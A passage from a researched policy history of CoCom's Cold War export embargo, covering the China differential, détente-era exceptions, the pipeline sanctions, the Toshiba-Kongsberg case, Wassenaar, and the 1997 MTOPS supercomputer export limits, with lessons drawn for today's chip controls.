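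Finally, the embargo's burden was usually tolerable. Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre used national lists and interviews to estimate that 86 items were embargoed in November 1949, 285 in January 1952, at the height of the Korean War, and 170 after a major cut in August 1954. The communist countries also wanted less Western trade than they might have. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, points out that Stalin had kept the Soviet bloc out of the Marshall Plan, the American program for rebuilding Europe, so companies had less business to lose.

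### The stricter embargo on China

CoCom's members agreed on their widest embargo during the Korean War, and it restricted trade with China more than trade with the Soviet Union. According to Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, President Truman's National Security Council had earlier opposed severe restrictions on China in a paper. The council argued that the allies were unlikely to join in, that British support was essential, and that harsh controls would push China toward Moscow.

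The war overrode that advice. In December 1950 the United States stopped nearly all its trade with China, and in January 1952 CoCom's members adopted tighter controls on China than on the Soviet Union, a gap officials called the "China differential". Washington wanted a separate organization for the Far East, but Britain, France and Canada resisted, so the allies compromised on a China Committee inside CoCom. Japan joined both bodies that September. Under heavy American pressure it also promised to follow the wider US embargo, although China had once supplied a quarter of Japan's imports.

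After the armistice of July 1953, the allies saw less reason for the extra controls on China, but they could not remove them without American consent. The August 1954 cut made the problem worse because it shortened the list for the Soviet bloc but not the one for China. A British manufacturer could now sell goods to the Soviet Union that it could not sell to China, even though the Soviet Union could pass them on.

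Kalijarvi (1957), a State Department official, told the secretary of state in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* that the United States had "forestalled all attempts to revise these controls". He also reported that members had meanwhile put forward exceptions worth $3 million in 1954, $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956.

A loophole made this growth possible. According to the CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957), members in late 1956 relied mostly on a procedure that let them sell items on the special China list, and a few others, and notify the other members only afterward. The American veto kept the items on the list but could not stop these sales. Recorded Chinese imports of metals and machinery doubled in 1956.

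The extra controls were also straining Washington's alliances while having little economic effect on China. The CIA estimated that reducing them to the level applied to the Soviet Union would save China about $35 million a year through cheaper transport and lower premiums on restricted goods, when its trade with non-communist countries was worth nearly $1 billion. The agency doubted that the change would give China many goods it was not already getting through other countries.

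In December 1955 the US National Security Council discussed a British decision to cut the China controls unilaterally, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. In the spring of 1957 London told Washington that any combined list for China and Russia had to be one that "could command general respect", as the British ambassador reminded American officials (Caccia, 1957, *Letter From the British Ambassador (Caccia) to the Deputy Under Secretary*). London also warned that simply moving items from the China list to the Russia list would not be acceptable.

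In April 1957 the State Department agreed to ease the allied restrictions on China and proposed tighter ones on the Soviet bloc (*U.S. Agrees To Ease China Trade Ban*, 1957). On May 7 France proposed ending the differential between the two sets of restrictions within six months to a year. The United States offered its own plan the same day, but neither won unanimous support. On May 21 a group of other delegates offered a compromise, which the United States and most members accepted but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal refused. A Foreign Office minister told the House of Commons that week that "we are not going to fritter about with this problem" (*Trade With China*, 1957).

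On May 30 the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, announced that Britain would "adopt the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc". He told Parliament that he expected most other member countries to follow, according to Hansard (1957), the parliamentary record. Kenneth Younger, an opposition member, welcomed the change but complained that talks had dragged on for over three years. He said such rigidity "makes nonsense altogether of consultation".

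The differential ended that year. On June 5, President Eisenhower said he saw little advantage in keeping it, though he did not call for its complete removal, according to an editors' note to Macmillan's *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* (1957). The United States kept its own total embargo on China until 1971. The CIA thought the embargo would cost China about $75 million a year in lost sales and remittances, but it also thought China could buy nearly every American product elsewhere.

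Britain stayed in CoCom. Lloyd promised to keep cooperating on controls and left the embargo unchanged for goods barred to both the Soviet bloc and China. Only the part of the embargo that lacked support ended. The unanimity rule had kept that part formally in force for almost four years after the armistice, although members were already bypassing it in their sales by the last of those years.

### Exceptions in the 1970s

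The industrial list changed little over the next two decades. Cupitt and McIntyre counted 156 embargoed items in 1969 and 149 in 1976. An item could be broad or narrow, so these counts only roughly measure how strict the embargo was. Most of the loosening came through exceptions, as it had with China. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, before adjusting for inflation. CoCom approved about 500 exceptions a year from 1971 to 1973 and more than twice as many in the next two years.

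| Requests for exceptions | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,380 | 1,798 | 1,057 | 1,087 |
| From the United States | 567 | 798 | 457 | 419 |
| Approved | 1,243 | 1,646 | 884 | 836 |
| Refused | 12 | 22 | 36 | 31 |
| American requests refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Withdrawn or pending | 125 | 130 | 137 | 220 |

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a scholarly article on CoCom's lessons for controls on China, puts the number of exceptions in the thousands per year. Official counts are lower, peaking at 1,646 approvals in 1975, with 1,035 in 1978, but they support the article's larger point that members asked for exceptions much more often during détente, the easing of relations between Washington and Moscow.

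The United States made about two-fifths of the requests. American officials could explain part of this share by pointing to computers, which were among the most common items on the embargo list and for which American firms were often the preferred or only suppliers. The United States also blocked other members' requests most often, objecting in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977. Europeans complained that Washington was hypocritical to lecture them about vigilance while sending CoCom more requests than anyone else.

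The low refusal rate does not prove that members approved whatever came before them, because governments kept some contentious sales away from CoCom and may have abandoned others after objections. In January 1975 the United States and Britain objected to a West German plan to build a nuclear power plant at Kaliningrad, in the Soviet Union. Bonn dropped the project in March 1976 and blamed a disagreement with Moscow over electricity for West Berlin. Many observers suspected that the American objections were the real reason, but German officials later disagreed on whether CoCom had given its final approval.

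### Nixon's decisions in 1972

CoCom required unanimity, so the United States could veto other members' exports, but a veto lasted only as long as the president was willing to maintain it. In March 1972 President Nixon withdrew earlier US objections to other members' plans to sell Poland the technology for making integrated circuits. The Defense and Commerce departments both opposed the decision, according to *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a study by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The sale was the first export of this technology to the Soviet bloc.

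The best-known sale of the period involved Bryant Grinder, an American company whose machines ground parts for precision ball bearings, which have both civilian and military uses, including in missile guidance. GAO withheld the company's name in its study, but one of the cases closely matches the sale. In 1961 Commerce had revoked licenses to export such machines to the Soviet Union. When the question came up again in 1972, the interagency operating committee, a forerunner of the body that now hears disputes over chip licenses, voted unanimously to recommend denial. The White House received the recommendation just before Nixon traveled to Moscow and never adopted it.

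After his return, officials reconsidered, arguing that the Soviets could buy comparable machines elsewhere. Commerce sent a technician to a factory in Switzerland, which was not a CoCom member, to watch American and Swiss grinders work side by side, and he judged them comparable. Defense then withdrew its objection without asking whether the Swiss could be persuaded to stop selling, and the committee reversed itself with little discussion. Commerce issued the licenses four months after the unanimous vote against them. Reviewers knew that the machines would probably ease a Soviet military shortage of precision bearings. GAO noted that Nixon's stated policy ruled out foreign availability as a reason to approve exports of such military value.

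*Hard Then, Harder Now* presents this sale as a CoCom exception, but it may not have needed one. GAO reports that recent attempts to control such machines through CoCom had failed, which suggests that Washington was lifting a restriction its allies had declined to share. The sale still shows how hard it was to maintain a unilateral control when a neutral country sold an equivalent product, and how little officials' unanimous advice counted once the president wanted better relations with Moscow.

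The sale may also have weakened Washington's standing to object to others. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, as the United States asked for more exceptions, other members did too, and in some cases they ignored CoCom altogether. French officials later defended a sale of milling machines to the Soviet Union partly by saying that détente was "in vogue" at the time. Knowing about such French sales helped persuade the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine to make its own illegal sale in the 1980s.

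But Washington also followed its allies, and each government could justify its own sales by pointing to another's. When American officials approved computer-controlled machine tools for the Soviet Union's Kama River truck plant in 1972, they noted that another CoCom member had already obtained exceptions for similar equipment. They also cited suppliers in Sweden, West Germany and Italy.

By 1979 CoCom's members were again divided over China. Washington was building closer ties with Beijing, and West German officials feared a new China differential, this time in China's favor. They told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom might disintegrate if it stopped treating all communist countries alike.

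## CoCom's crises and its end, 1979 to 1996

Détente ended when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The United States, which had requested exceptions more often than any other member in the 1970s, now wanted a longer embargo list and stricter reviews. Its allies still wanted to trade, and two public crises followed in the 1980s. CoCom survived both, but its members dissolved it in 1994, just over two years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

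### How the list grew after Afghanistan

Some of the Soviet units that invaded Afghanistan rode in trucks from the Kama River plant, whose American equipment officials in Washington had judged nonstrategic. Members of Congress who distrusted détente publicized the trucks, and control officials concluded that they risked seeing a machine's products in a Soviet convoy if they approved it, but risked nothing by keeping a harmless machine on the list. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, which the political scientist Jennifer Lind wrote with Mastanduno, calls this a "better safe than sorry" mentality.

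The Pentagon also favored a longer list. In 1976 an advisory panel under Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, had urged the Defense Department to worry less about finished goods and more about the knowledge needed to design and make them. That advice might have shortened the list, but the department compiled a new catalogue of critical technologies in 15 broad fields. According to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), the catalogue ran to 800 pages and included some technologies with no military significance. Bucy's panel had also argued that everyday use of computers would better prepare the Soviets to develop advanced technology, an argument that made almost any computer a candidate for control.

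After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington pressed the other CoCom members to tighten restrictions on personal computers, including common commercial models. The Pentagon was still defending these restrictions in the 1980s, when, as *The Economist* noted, the computers "could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places". Enforcing such controls cost a country's own companies sales without depriving Moscow of anything. Each such item also gave governments another reason to doubt the rest of the list and gave licensing officers more applications to check.

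American companies had the same complaint about controls that only Washington applied. By Wrubel's count, the US control list of the late 1980s had 214 numbered categories, of which only 124 matched CoCom's. Even on shared items, a company that followed the rules could lose business to one that did not. In 1976 an American firm, Cyril Bath, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. Washington refused, then changed its mind because a French supplier was selling the Soviets similar machines, and asked CoCom for an exception. CoCom refused because France had never admitted to the sales, and Cyril Bath did not get the contract.

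Presidents Carter and Reagan also restricted exports to show disapproval of Soviet conduct, such as the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky. The Export Administration Act of 1979 authorized these foreign-policy controls. Some of them covered goods that CoCom allowed, including equipment for oil and gas exploration. Exporters called this "light switch" diplomacy because they could not tell when a contract would become illegal. Other CoCom members refused to let Washington use the committee for foreign-policy controls, and in 1982 Washington tried to impose one on European companies directly.

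### The gas pipeline, 1981 to 1982

From 1979 the Soviet Union negotiated with Western Europe over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* put the pipeline's planned capacity at 35 billion cubic meters a year, for buyers in West Germany, France, Italy, Austria and elsewhere. Carter raised no objection when West Germany approved the project in 1980, but the Reagan administration opposed it from the start.

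On December 13, 1981, Poland's communist government declared martial law. Reagan blamed Moscow and announced sanctions on December 29. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the sanctions stopped General Electric from exporting rotors for the compressors that European companies were to supply for the pipeline. France and West Germany said they would go on equipping it.

In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies making oil and gas equipment under American licenses. The Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline Info Pack* (1982) dates the new controls from June 22. They covered factories in Europe, contracts that European governments supported, and exports that were legal in the countries concerned.

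Allied governments were furious. Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister, blamed the policy for layoffs and said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." France's foreign minister warned that it might be the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, an American company, to deliver its compressors, so the subsidiary had to disobey either Paris or Washington. In late August a freighter left Le Havre for the Soviet port of Riga carrying three compressors. The United States responded with what it called a temporary ban on exports of American goods and technology to Dresser France and another French manufacturer, Creusot-Loire. *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, said that Britain, West Germany and Italy had by then also ordered their companies to proceed.

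The Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) defended the sanctions, arguing that they drew attention to the Soviet economy's vulnerability to Western trade sanctions and to the danger of Europe depending on Soviet energy. Both points had some merit, but neither required Washington to penalize allied companies, and the penalties turned a dispute with Moscow into one among allies.

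Reagan lifted the sanctions on November 13, 1982, 144 days after the extension took effect, though conditions in Poland had hardly eased. The CIA had expected the Soviets to be able to start the first gas deliveries in 1984 through existing lines, even with the embargo.

Reagan used American law because he could not have won this argument in CoCom, where each government buying the gas had a veto. This let him impose, extend and lift the sanctions without anyone else's consent. But once four allied governments had ordered their companies to ignore the ban, he could keep it only by punishing more companies. The United States had met milder resistance over steel pipe in 1962.

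### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

The pipeline dispute was about a control that most of the allies rejected. The Toshiba-Kongsberg case involved machines that every member had agreed to withhold, but a member's companies sold them anyway and its licensing officers failed to notice.

American forces tracked Soviet submarines partly by the sound of their propellers. According to Wrubel, a spy ring led by the American sailor John Walker showed Moscow how well this worked, and Moscow went looking for tools that could make quieter propellers. In 1980 a Soviet trade organization, Tekmashimport, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, which was about half owned by the electronics company Toshiba. The Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk supplied the computer controls through a trading subsidiary.

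The parties signed five contracts in 1981. Toshiba Machine sold four milling machines for $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Each stood two stories high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. They could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, and CoCom barred exports of machines with three or more. The company therefore told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg gave Norwegian officials a similar story and described some of its equipment as spare parts. The machines went to a shipyard instead. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviets four smaller five-axis machines disguised as drilling equipment.

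The declared model did not appear in Toshiba's sales brochures, but nobody in the Japanese ministry questioned the license. Japanese and Norwegian engineers visited the Soviet Union six times to install the machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times. Norway had only six officials for all its export licensing.

Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests. It reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling the Soviets similar equipment in breach of CoCom's rules, because refusing the order now seemed only to give the business to a competitor. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that the French government later defended those sales as only "slightly above" the limits and said that CoCom "did not work very well".

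Accounts of how the sale was discovered differ. Japanese officials said that Wako Koeki's manager in Moscow threatened in December 1985 to expose it unless someone paid him, then wrote to CoCom when nobody did. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from several clues. Japan reopened its inquiry in April 1987 at American urging, and a Detroit newspaper made the sale public on April 27, about six years after the first contracts.

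Estimates of the damage varied widely. One Pentagon official thought the Soviets had saved seven to ten years of propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare to make up for it. King's College London cites figures from $1 billion to $100 billion and considers the true cost hard to determine. Soviet engineers were also making their own advances, so not every quieter submarine was due to the machines. American officials also changed their minds about which machines had mattered, concluding that the five-axis models had made the submarine propellers and the nine-axis models had made propellers for aircraft carriers.

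### What Japan, Norway and Congress did

Within weeks, on April 30, Japanese police raided 14 Toshiba Machine offices and homes. In May the government barred the company from all trade with the Soviet bloc for a year, and on July 1 the chairman and the president of the parent company resigned. According to the chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987), the trade ministry then expanded its staff of export examiners to 63. On September 4 Japan's parliament raised the maximum prison term for violations from three years to five and the longest administrative ban from one year to three. It also extended the law to services.

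Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and charged its sales manager. It could not charge anyone else with breaking export controls, because the two-year limit on such prosecutions expired in June 1987, a few weeks after the sale became public. The government then proposed a limit of ten years, prison terms of up to five years and more licensing officers. CoCom's members held a special meeting that July and agreed to pay more attention to licensing and enforcement. That November, Multinational Monitor (1987) still judged that the scandal had set back the campaign to loosen export controls.

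Many members of Congress wanted to punish the companies themselves, and one smashed a Toshiba radio in public. The administration opposed mandatory sanctions. The State Department argued in its position papers that they would invite retaliation and discourage the cooperation that Japan and Norway had just begun to offer. It also warned that exact rules would teach exporters how to avoid penalties, and preferred to "keep precise standards vague and discretion maximal". Congress could reply that the reforms had followed the threat of punishment. The Senate was already debating sanctions when Toshiba's leaders resigned, though the company's chairman denied that the debate had influenced him.

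The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act, which became law on August 23, 1988, required the president to sanction Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years. Reagan carried this out in an order of December 27, 1988, which barred federal agencies from buying from the two companies or their parents, with some exceptions (Reagan Library, 1988). The import ban was narrower. It covered products made by Toshiba Machine and the Kongsberg trading company, according to a customs notice in the Federal Register (1996), so it did not apply to the parent company Toshiba's televisions and video recorders. Galeev and Sastry are therefore wrong that the United States banned all Toshiba imports.

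The act also set penalties for future violators. These penalties remain in the U.S. Code under *Multilateral export control violations*. If the president determines that a foreign company has broken a CoCom control and substantially strengthened Soviet forces in certain fields, he must bar the company from federal contracts and the American market for two to five years. The obligation is weaker than it looks because only the president can make that finding. Spare parts, existing contracts and essential defense supplies are exempt.

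Another clause may have been better designed. It spares a parent company that did not knowingly break the rules, but only if its government already had an effective control system, with adequate penalties, trained enforcement officers and enough technical expertise to check applications. This gave large companies a reason to want stricter enforcement at home. The clause's effect is hard to judge, because Japan had already tightened its law by then and Norway was preparing to.

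The penalties on the named companies held for the full three years and expired on December 28, 1991, the week the Soviet Union dissolved. Because Congress had not repealed it, the section on future violators was still in the U.S. Code in September 2025, with its references to CoCom and the "Soviet and East bloc" intact, although CoCom's rules ended in 1994.

### The end of CoCom

The members began cutting the industrial list in 1990, as communist rule ended in Eastern Europe. Casey writes that after the Soviet Union broke up in late 1991, many of America's allies saw CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia and its neighbors into the world economy. In his 1992 history, Mastanduno found that without a direct military threat, there was little to sustain Western Europe's interest in an embargo. The United States was ambivalent. By 1993 the members had agreed to close the committee, and it ceased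 operations on March 31, 1994.

The unanimity rule could keep individual items on the control list, but it could not preserve CoCom once no government was determined to save it. CoCom was also easy to dissolve because of the same informality that had helped governments join in 1949.

CoCom's replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996. Its 42 members include Russia and other former CoCom targets. Members share a list of controlled arms and dual-use goods, but each government decides its own licenses.

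| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Soviet bloc, China and other communist states | None |
| Largest membership | 17 | 42 |
| Changes to the list | Unanimous | Unanimous |
| Sale of a listed item | For the most sensitive goods, every member had to agree | Each government decides and informs the others |
| Sale that another member has refused | Forbidden | Allowed after consultation |

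Under both CoCom and Wassenaar, one member can block an addition to the control list. Under Wassenaar, however, no member can block another's sale, and the members who can block additions include Russia, which many of the others now want to restrain. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Russia has held up new entries and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence. China is not a member, so it has not accepted the controls, and they do not name it as a target.

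Wassenaar's designers wanted to stop weapons from reaching unstable states, and later terrorist groups, without interfering with ordinary civilian trade, rather than to rebuild CoCom. A large membership was an advantage for that purpose. John Holum, a senior State Department official, told a Senate hearing in 2000 that "Wassenaar is not and cannot be COCOM". A year later the Senate Banking Committee called it "the least effective" of the international control regimes, pointing out that members could approve exports that other members had refused.

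### The evidence on whether CoCom worked

In the best-known estimate, the Defense Department calculated that the American lead over the Soviet Union in microelectronics had shrunk from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years in the mid-1980s. It based the estimate on documents passed to the West by a KGB source code-named Farewell, who worked in Directorate T, the section responsible for collecting Western technology.

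The estimate is evidence that the controls leaked, but it is little evidence of what would have happened without them. It also fits poorly with a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, that controls had contributed to a lead of about two to five years in electronics. If he was right, the lead was already small before most of the reported losses. The Pentagon also had a reason to stress the losses, since it was arguing for stricter controls.

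John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said in 1982 that the Soviets had acquired about 75 percent of their militarily significant Western items through their intelligence services, by open collection as well as theft. Around a thousand KGB agents worked on this worldwide, a hundred of them from the embassy in Tokyo. A 1985 government report, cited by Wrubel, estimated that as many as 5,000 Soviet military research projects had benefited. These figures are evidence that much technology got past the controls, but also that the controls restricted purchases, since a country that could buy freely would not have needed a thousand agents.

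In a 1981 study, Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet technology imports, judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development because it helped to delay progress. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats the study as authoritative. Hanson's work predates the Farewell estimate and the Toshiba disclosures, so it is stronger evidence about CoCom's first three decades than about its last decade.

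The Soviet economy's failings make the embargo's effect hard to isolate. Factory managers had output quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods. Hanson found that plant managers made British suppliers of chemical equipment rewrite an instruction to open a valve to say that the operator should use both hands and turn it three times counterclockwise. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee competing for the same IBM computer. Some of the technology that evaded the embargo therefore helped the Soviets little. The Toshiba machines were more useful because the sellers installed them and contracted to service them, so the shipyard only had to use them. An AI chip is closer to those machines than to a stolen blueprint, since a Chinese company can run it without learning to make it.

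### Lind and Mastanduno's argument

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from this history for controls on China. First, a list of controls that starts small grows, which burdens enforcement and tempts members to defect. Second, the target evades the controls through theft, front companies and third countries. Third, the leading country, frustrated by its partners, starts to penalize their companies and damages its alliances. They add that conditions are worse now. The Soviet bloc never accounted for more than about 10 percent of the members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Chinese companies are also far better than Soviet ones at using foreign technology.

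Galeev and Sastry read the same history more favorably. They write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", though they also call the results mixed and enforcement CoCom's greatest weakness. The two sides differ partly over what counts as success. CoCom plainly failed to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military rival, but even Lind and Mastanduno allow that the controls plausibly helped the West stay ahead in technology. They also say that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its list of controlled goods was narrow.

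The lesson about growth has the weakest support of their three. CoCom's list grew during the Korean War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but it shrank by almost half between those crises, and members cut it again from 1990. Casey describes the expansions as infrequent. The list's length rose and fell with how threatened members felt, which is a more hopeful pattern for anyone designing a control, provided the rules allow the list to shrink.

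The lesson about leaks and the claim about strained alliances are both well supported. But the main example of strained alliances is the pipeline dispute, in which Reagan acted outside CoCom and against the wishes of members who could have vetoed him there. That dispute is stronger evidence against one government imposing its controls on its allies' companies than against a joint embargo. The Toshiba case badly strained relations between Washington and Tokyo, yet it ended with better enforcement. Spain joined CoCom in 1985, three years after the pipeline dispute, and Australia joined in 1989, two years after the Toshiba scandal.

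Lind and Mastanduno oppose proposals for a new CoCom. They think a formal body would force countries such as South Korea to choose openly between Washington and Beijing, and that Washington would then add aims unrelated to military technology. They prefer a few selective controls. Galeev and Sastry favor stronger multilateral institutions and better tracking of where chips go. Both pairs agree that controls need the cooperation of other supplier countries, but they disagree about whether a standing committee would secure that cooperation or discourage it. CoCom's own members dealt with this problem in 1949 by keeping their committee secret.

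## Computer speed limits set by Congress in 1997

After CoCom closed in 1994, no ally could veto an American computer sale, and the executive branch had much more freedom to set the rules. President Clinton loosened them in January 1996. Congress responded in November 1997 by writing a speed limit into law and requiring a waiting period before any president could raise it. This is the closest precedent for putting a chip performance threshold in a statute.

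### Measuring computers and ranking countries

Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like today's total processing performance, this was a peak speed calculated from the hardware's specifications. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a license to export computers above 195 MTOPS, according to the CRS report *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). By 1994 the threshold was 1,500 MTOPS.

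The 1996 rules sorted countries into four tiers. Without a license, exporters could ship any computer to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS to tier 2, which included most of Latin America and Africa. Tier 3 contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Sales there to military buyers and weapons programs needed a license above 2,000 MTOPS, and all other sales needed one above 7,000. Between those limits, exporters decided for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

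This arrangement soon failed. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Hong Kong distributor reportedly sold a Sun Microsystems machine to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. Congress put new limits into the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, and Clinton signed it on November 18, 1997, despite two earlier veto threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

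### What the law required

The text remains as a note in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. An exporter had to notify Commerce before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to Defense, Energy, State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was then independent. If any of the five agencies objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a license. Otherwise the sale could go ahead. Commerce also had to check every such computer after delivery and explain to Congress each year why it had missed any.

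The president could change the 2,000 figure without a vote in Congress, but first had to send four committees a report covering three subjects:

- how far computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries
- all the potential military uses of computers at the new level
- the effect of those uses on American national security

The new level took effect 180 days after the report. Congress could pass a law to block the change in that time, but the act gave Congress no special procedure for doing so.

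The rules on countries were firmer. A president could add a country to tier 3 without waiting, but had to give Congress 120 days' notice before removing one. The president could not remove China or Russia, because the act barred removing nuclear-weapon states outside NATO. A similar clause covered India, Israel and Pakistan.

The 180-day wait applied only to raising the level that triggered advance notice. Commerce's regulations still set the ceiling above which every tier 3 buyer needed a license, so a president could raise that ceiling at once. For the next six months, the law would preserve only the ten-day review of sales below the new ceiling.

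### Five increases

Clinton raised the notice level four times and George W. Bush raised it once. The dates below come from McLoughlin and Fergusson, GAO, and rules of the Bureau of Export Administration (renamed BIS in 2002), including *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) and *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001).

| Announced | President | Notice level, MTOPS | In force | Legal wait | License ceiling for civilian buyers, MTOPS |
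|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | Clinton | 2,000 to 6,500 | January 2000 | 180 days | 7,000 to 12,300 |
| February 2000 | Clinton | 6,500 to 12,500 | August 14, 2000 | 180 days | 12,300 to 20,000 |
| August 2000 | Clinton | 12,500 to 28,000 | February 26, 2001 | 180 days | 20,000 to 28,000 |
| January 2001 | Clinton | 28,000 to 85,000 | March 20, 2001 | 60 days | 28,000 to 85,000 |
| January 2002 | Bush | 85,000 to 190,000 | March 3, 2002 | 60 days | 85,000 to 190,000 |

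From March 2001, the notice level and the license ceiling were the same. Computers above that level needed a license and computers below it needed no notice, so the ten-day review that Congress had created no longer applied to any sale, although Congress had not repealed it.

### Why the limit kept falling behind

Ordinary processors exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit in less than two years. By October 1999, an AMD processor was rated at 2,130 MTOPS and a Motorola processor at 2,469, according to GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999). Manufacturers also put several processors in one machine. The levels Clinton announced in July 1999, 6,500 and 12,300, were roughly the speeds of the four- and eight-processor Intel computers that the industry expected to sell a year later. Most components for these machines were not controlled, so a foreign buyer could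 import the parts and assemble a computer above the limit.

Buyers could also link many small computers into a cluster. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that by early 2000, engineers had built clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The license ceiling that year was 28,000 MTOPS even after the August increase. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

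Faster processors explain only part of the rise. The rating of a single Intel processor increased about fourfold between late 1999 and early 2002, from 1,710 to 6,500 MTOPS, while the notice level increased 95-fold. Much of the difference arose because officials began treating larger machines as ordinary computers. Eight-processor computers had guided the August 2000 increase, but the 2002 level matched a server with 32 Intel Itanium processors.

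The unit, MTOPS, was also flawed because it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out memory speed and the connections between processors, which both affect how quickly a computer finishes real work. Experts whom the Pentagon convened in December 1997, a month after the law passed, found that computers' actual performance could differ from their rating by a factor of two. By 2001, GAO, a Defense Department advisory board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, had all called for dropping MTOPS.

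### A shorter wait and a new measure

Congress cut the wait to 60 days on October 30, 2000, in the next defense authorization act. The amendment gives no reason, but the timetable suggests that Congress acted because each new level was out of date when it took effect. Since July 1999 the administration had promised to review its limits every six months, which was as long as the wait itself. The 12,500 level came into force on August 14, 2000, eleven days after Clinton announced its replacement. The cut did not apply to reports that Congress had already received, so the 28,000 level still waited the full 180 days. It then lasted 22 days before the 85,000 level replaced it.

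Congress let the president change the speed limit but wrote its unit, MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), into the law. In December 2001, the United States refused to support a European proposal to drop MTOPS from the Wassenaar controls on computers, partly because American law required it. In 2002, the Commerce Department told GAO that "statutory change is needed to replace or eliminate the MTOPS control metric".

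In December 2005 Wassenaar's members agreed on a new measure, adjusted peak performance, which counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more and adjusts the total for the type of processor. The United States adopted it in 2006. McLoughlin and Fergusson had thought the change might need Congress's approval, yet the text in the U.S. Code still referred to MTOPS in 2024. In 2017 President Trump delegated to the Secretary of Commerce the duty to report to Congress under these provisions.

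### What GAO found

GAO reviewed every increase and found the president's justification inadequate each time. The president's July 1999 report to Congress discussed the economic importance of the American computer industry but not the effect on national security. It also used terms such as "widely available" without defining them. The August 2000 report covered 22 military uses, although a study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce departments two years earlier had listed 172 at or below the new level. Defense officials said they lacked the resources for a new review. In March 2001 GAO told Congress that Clinton's last increase also lacked adequate justification.

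The 2002 increase had the weakest factual basis. The administration said that 32-processor Itanium servers would be widely available early that year and named ten companies that would make them. According to *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (GAO, 2002), GAO contacted all ten and found only one, Unisys, that did. An industry coalition co-chaired by a Unisys executive had requested the increase. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's military computing needs, but the administration's report to Congress did not assess how they would help China or Russia.

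The State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but maintained that the conclusion was right, because countries could build clusters that did most of the same work. GAO had called the controls ineffective for that reason in 2000. In 2002 it put more weight on the drawbacks of clusters, which are slower for some tasks and harder to run than to build. Pentagon officials disagreed among themselves on this point. GAO's objection to the missing analysis is therefore stronger than its suggestion that the limit could still have worked.

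*1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (GAO, 1999) also examined how the notices and checks worked. Between February 1998 and March 1999, exporters filed 938 notices and the agencies objected to 101 of them. Commerce then approved 16 licenses, denied six and returned 79 applications without a decision. Returning an application in effect blocked the sale, though in some cases the customer had already canceled the order or chosen a slower machine. Nine objections concerned buyers that had previously received such computers without a license. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected most often, 59 times, mainly to sales to China. An unrelated reorganization merged the agency into the State Department on March 31, 1999, which removed the law's most active reviewer.

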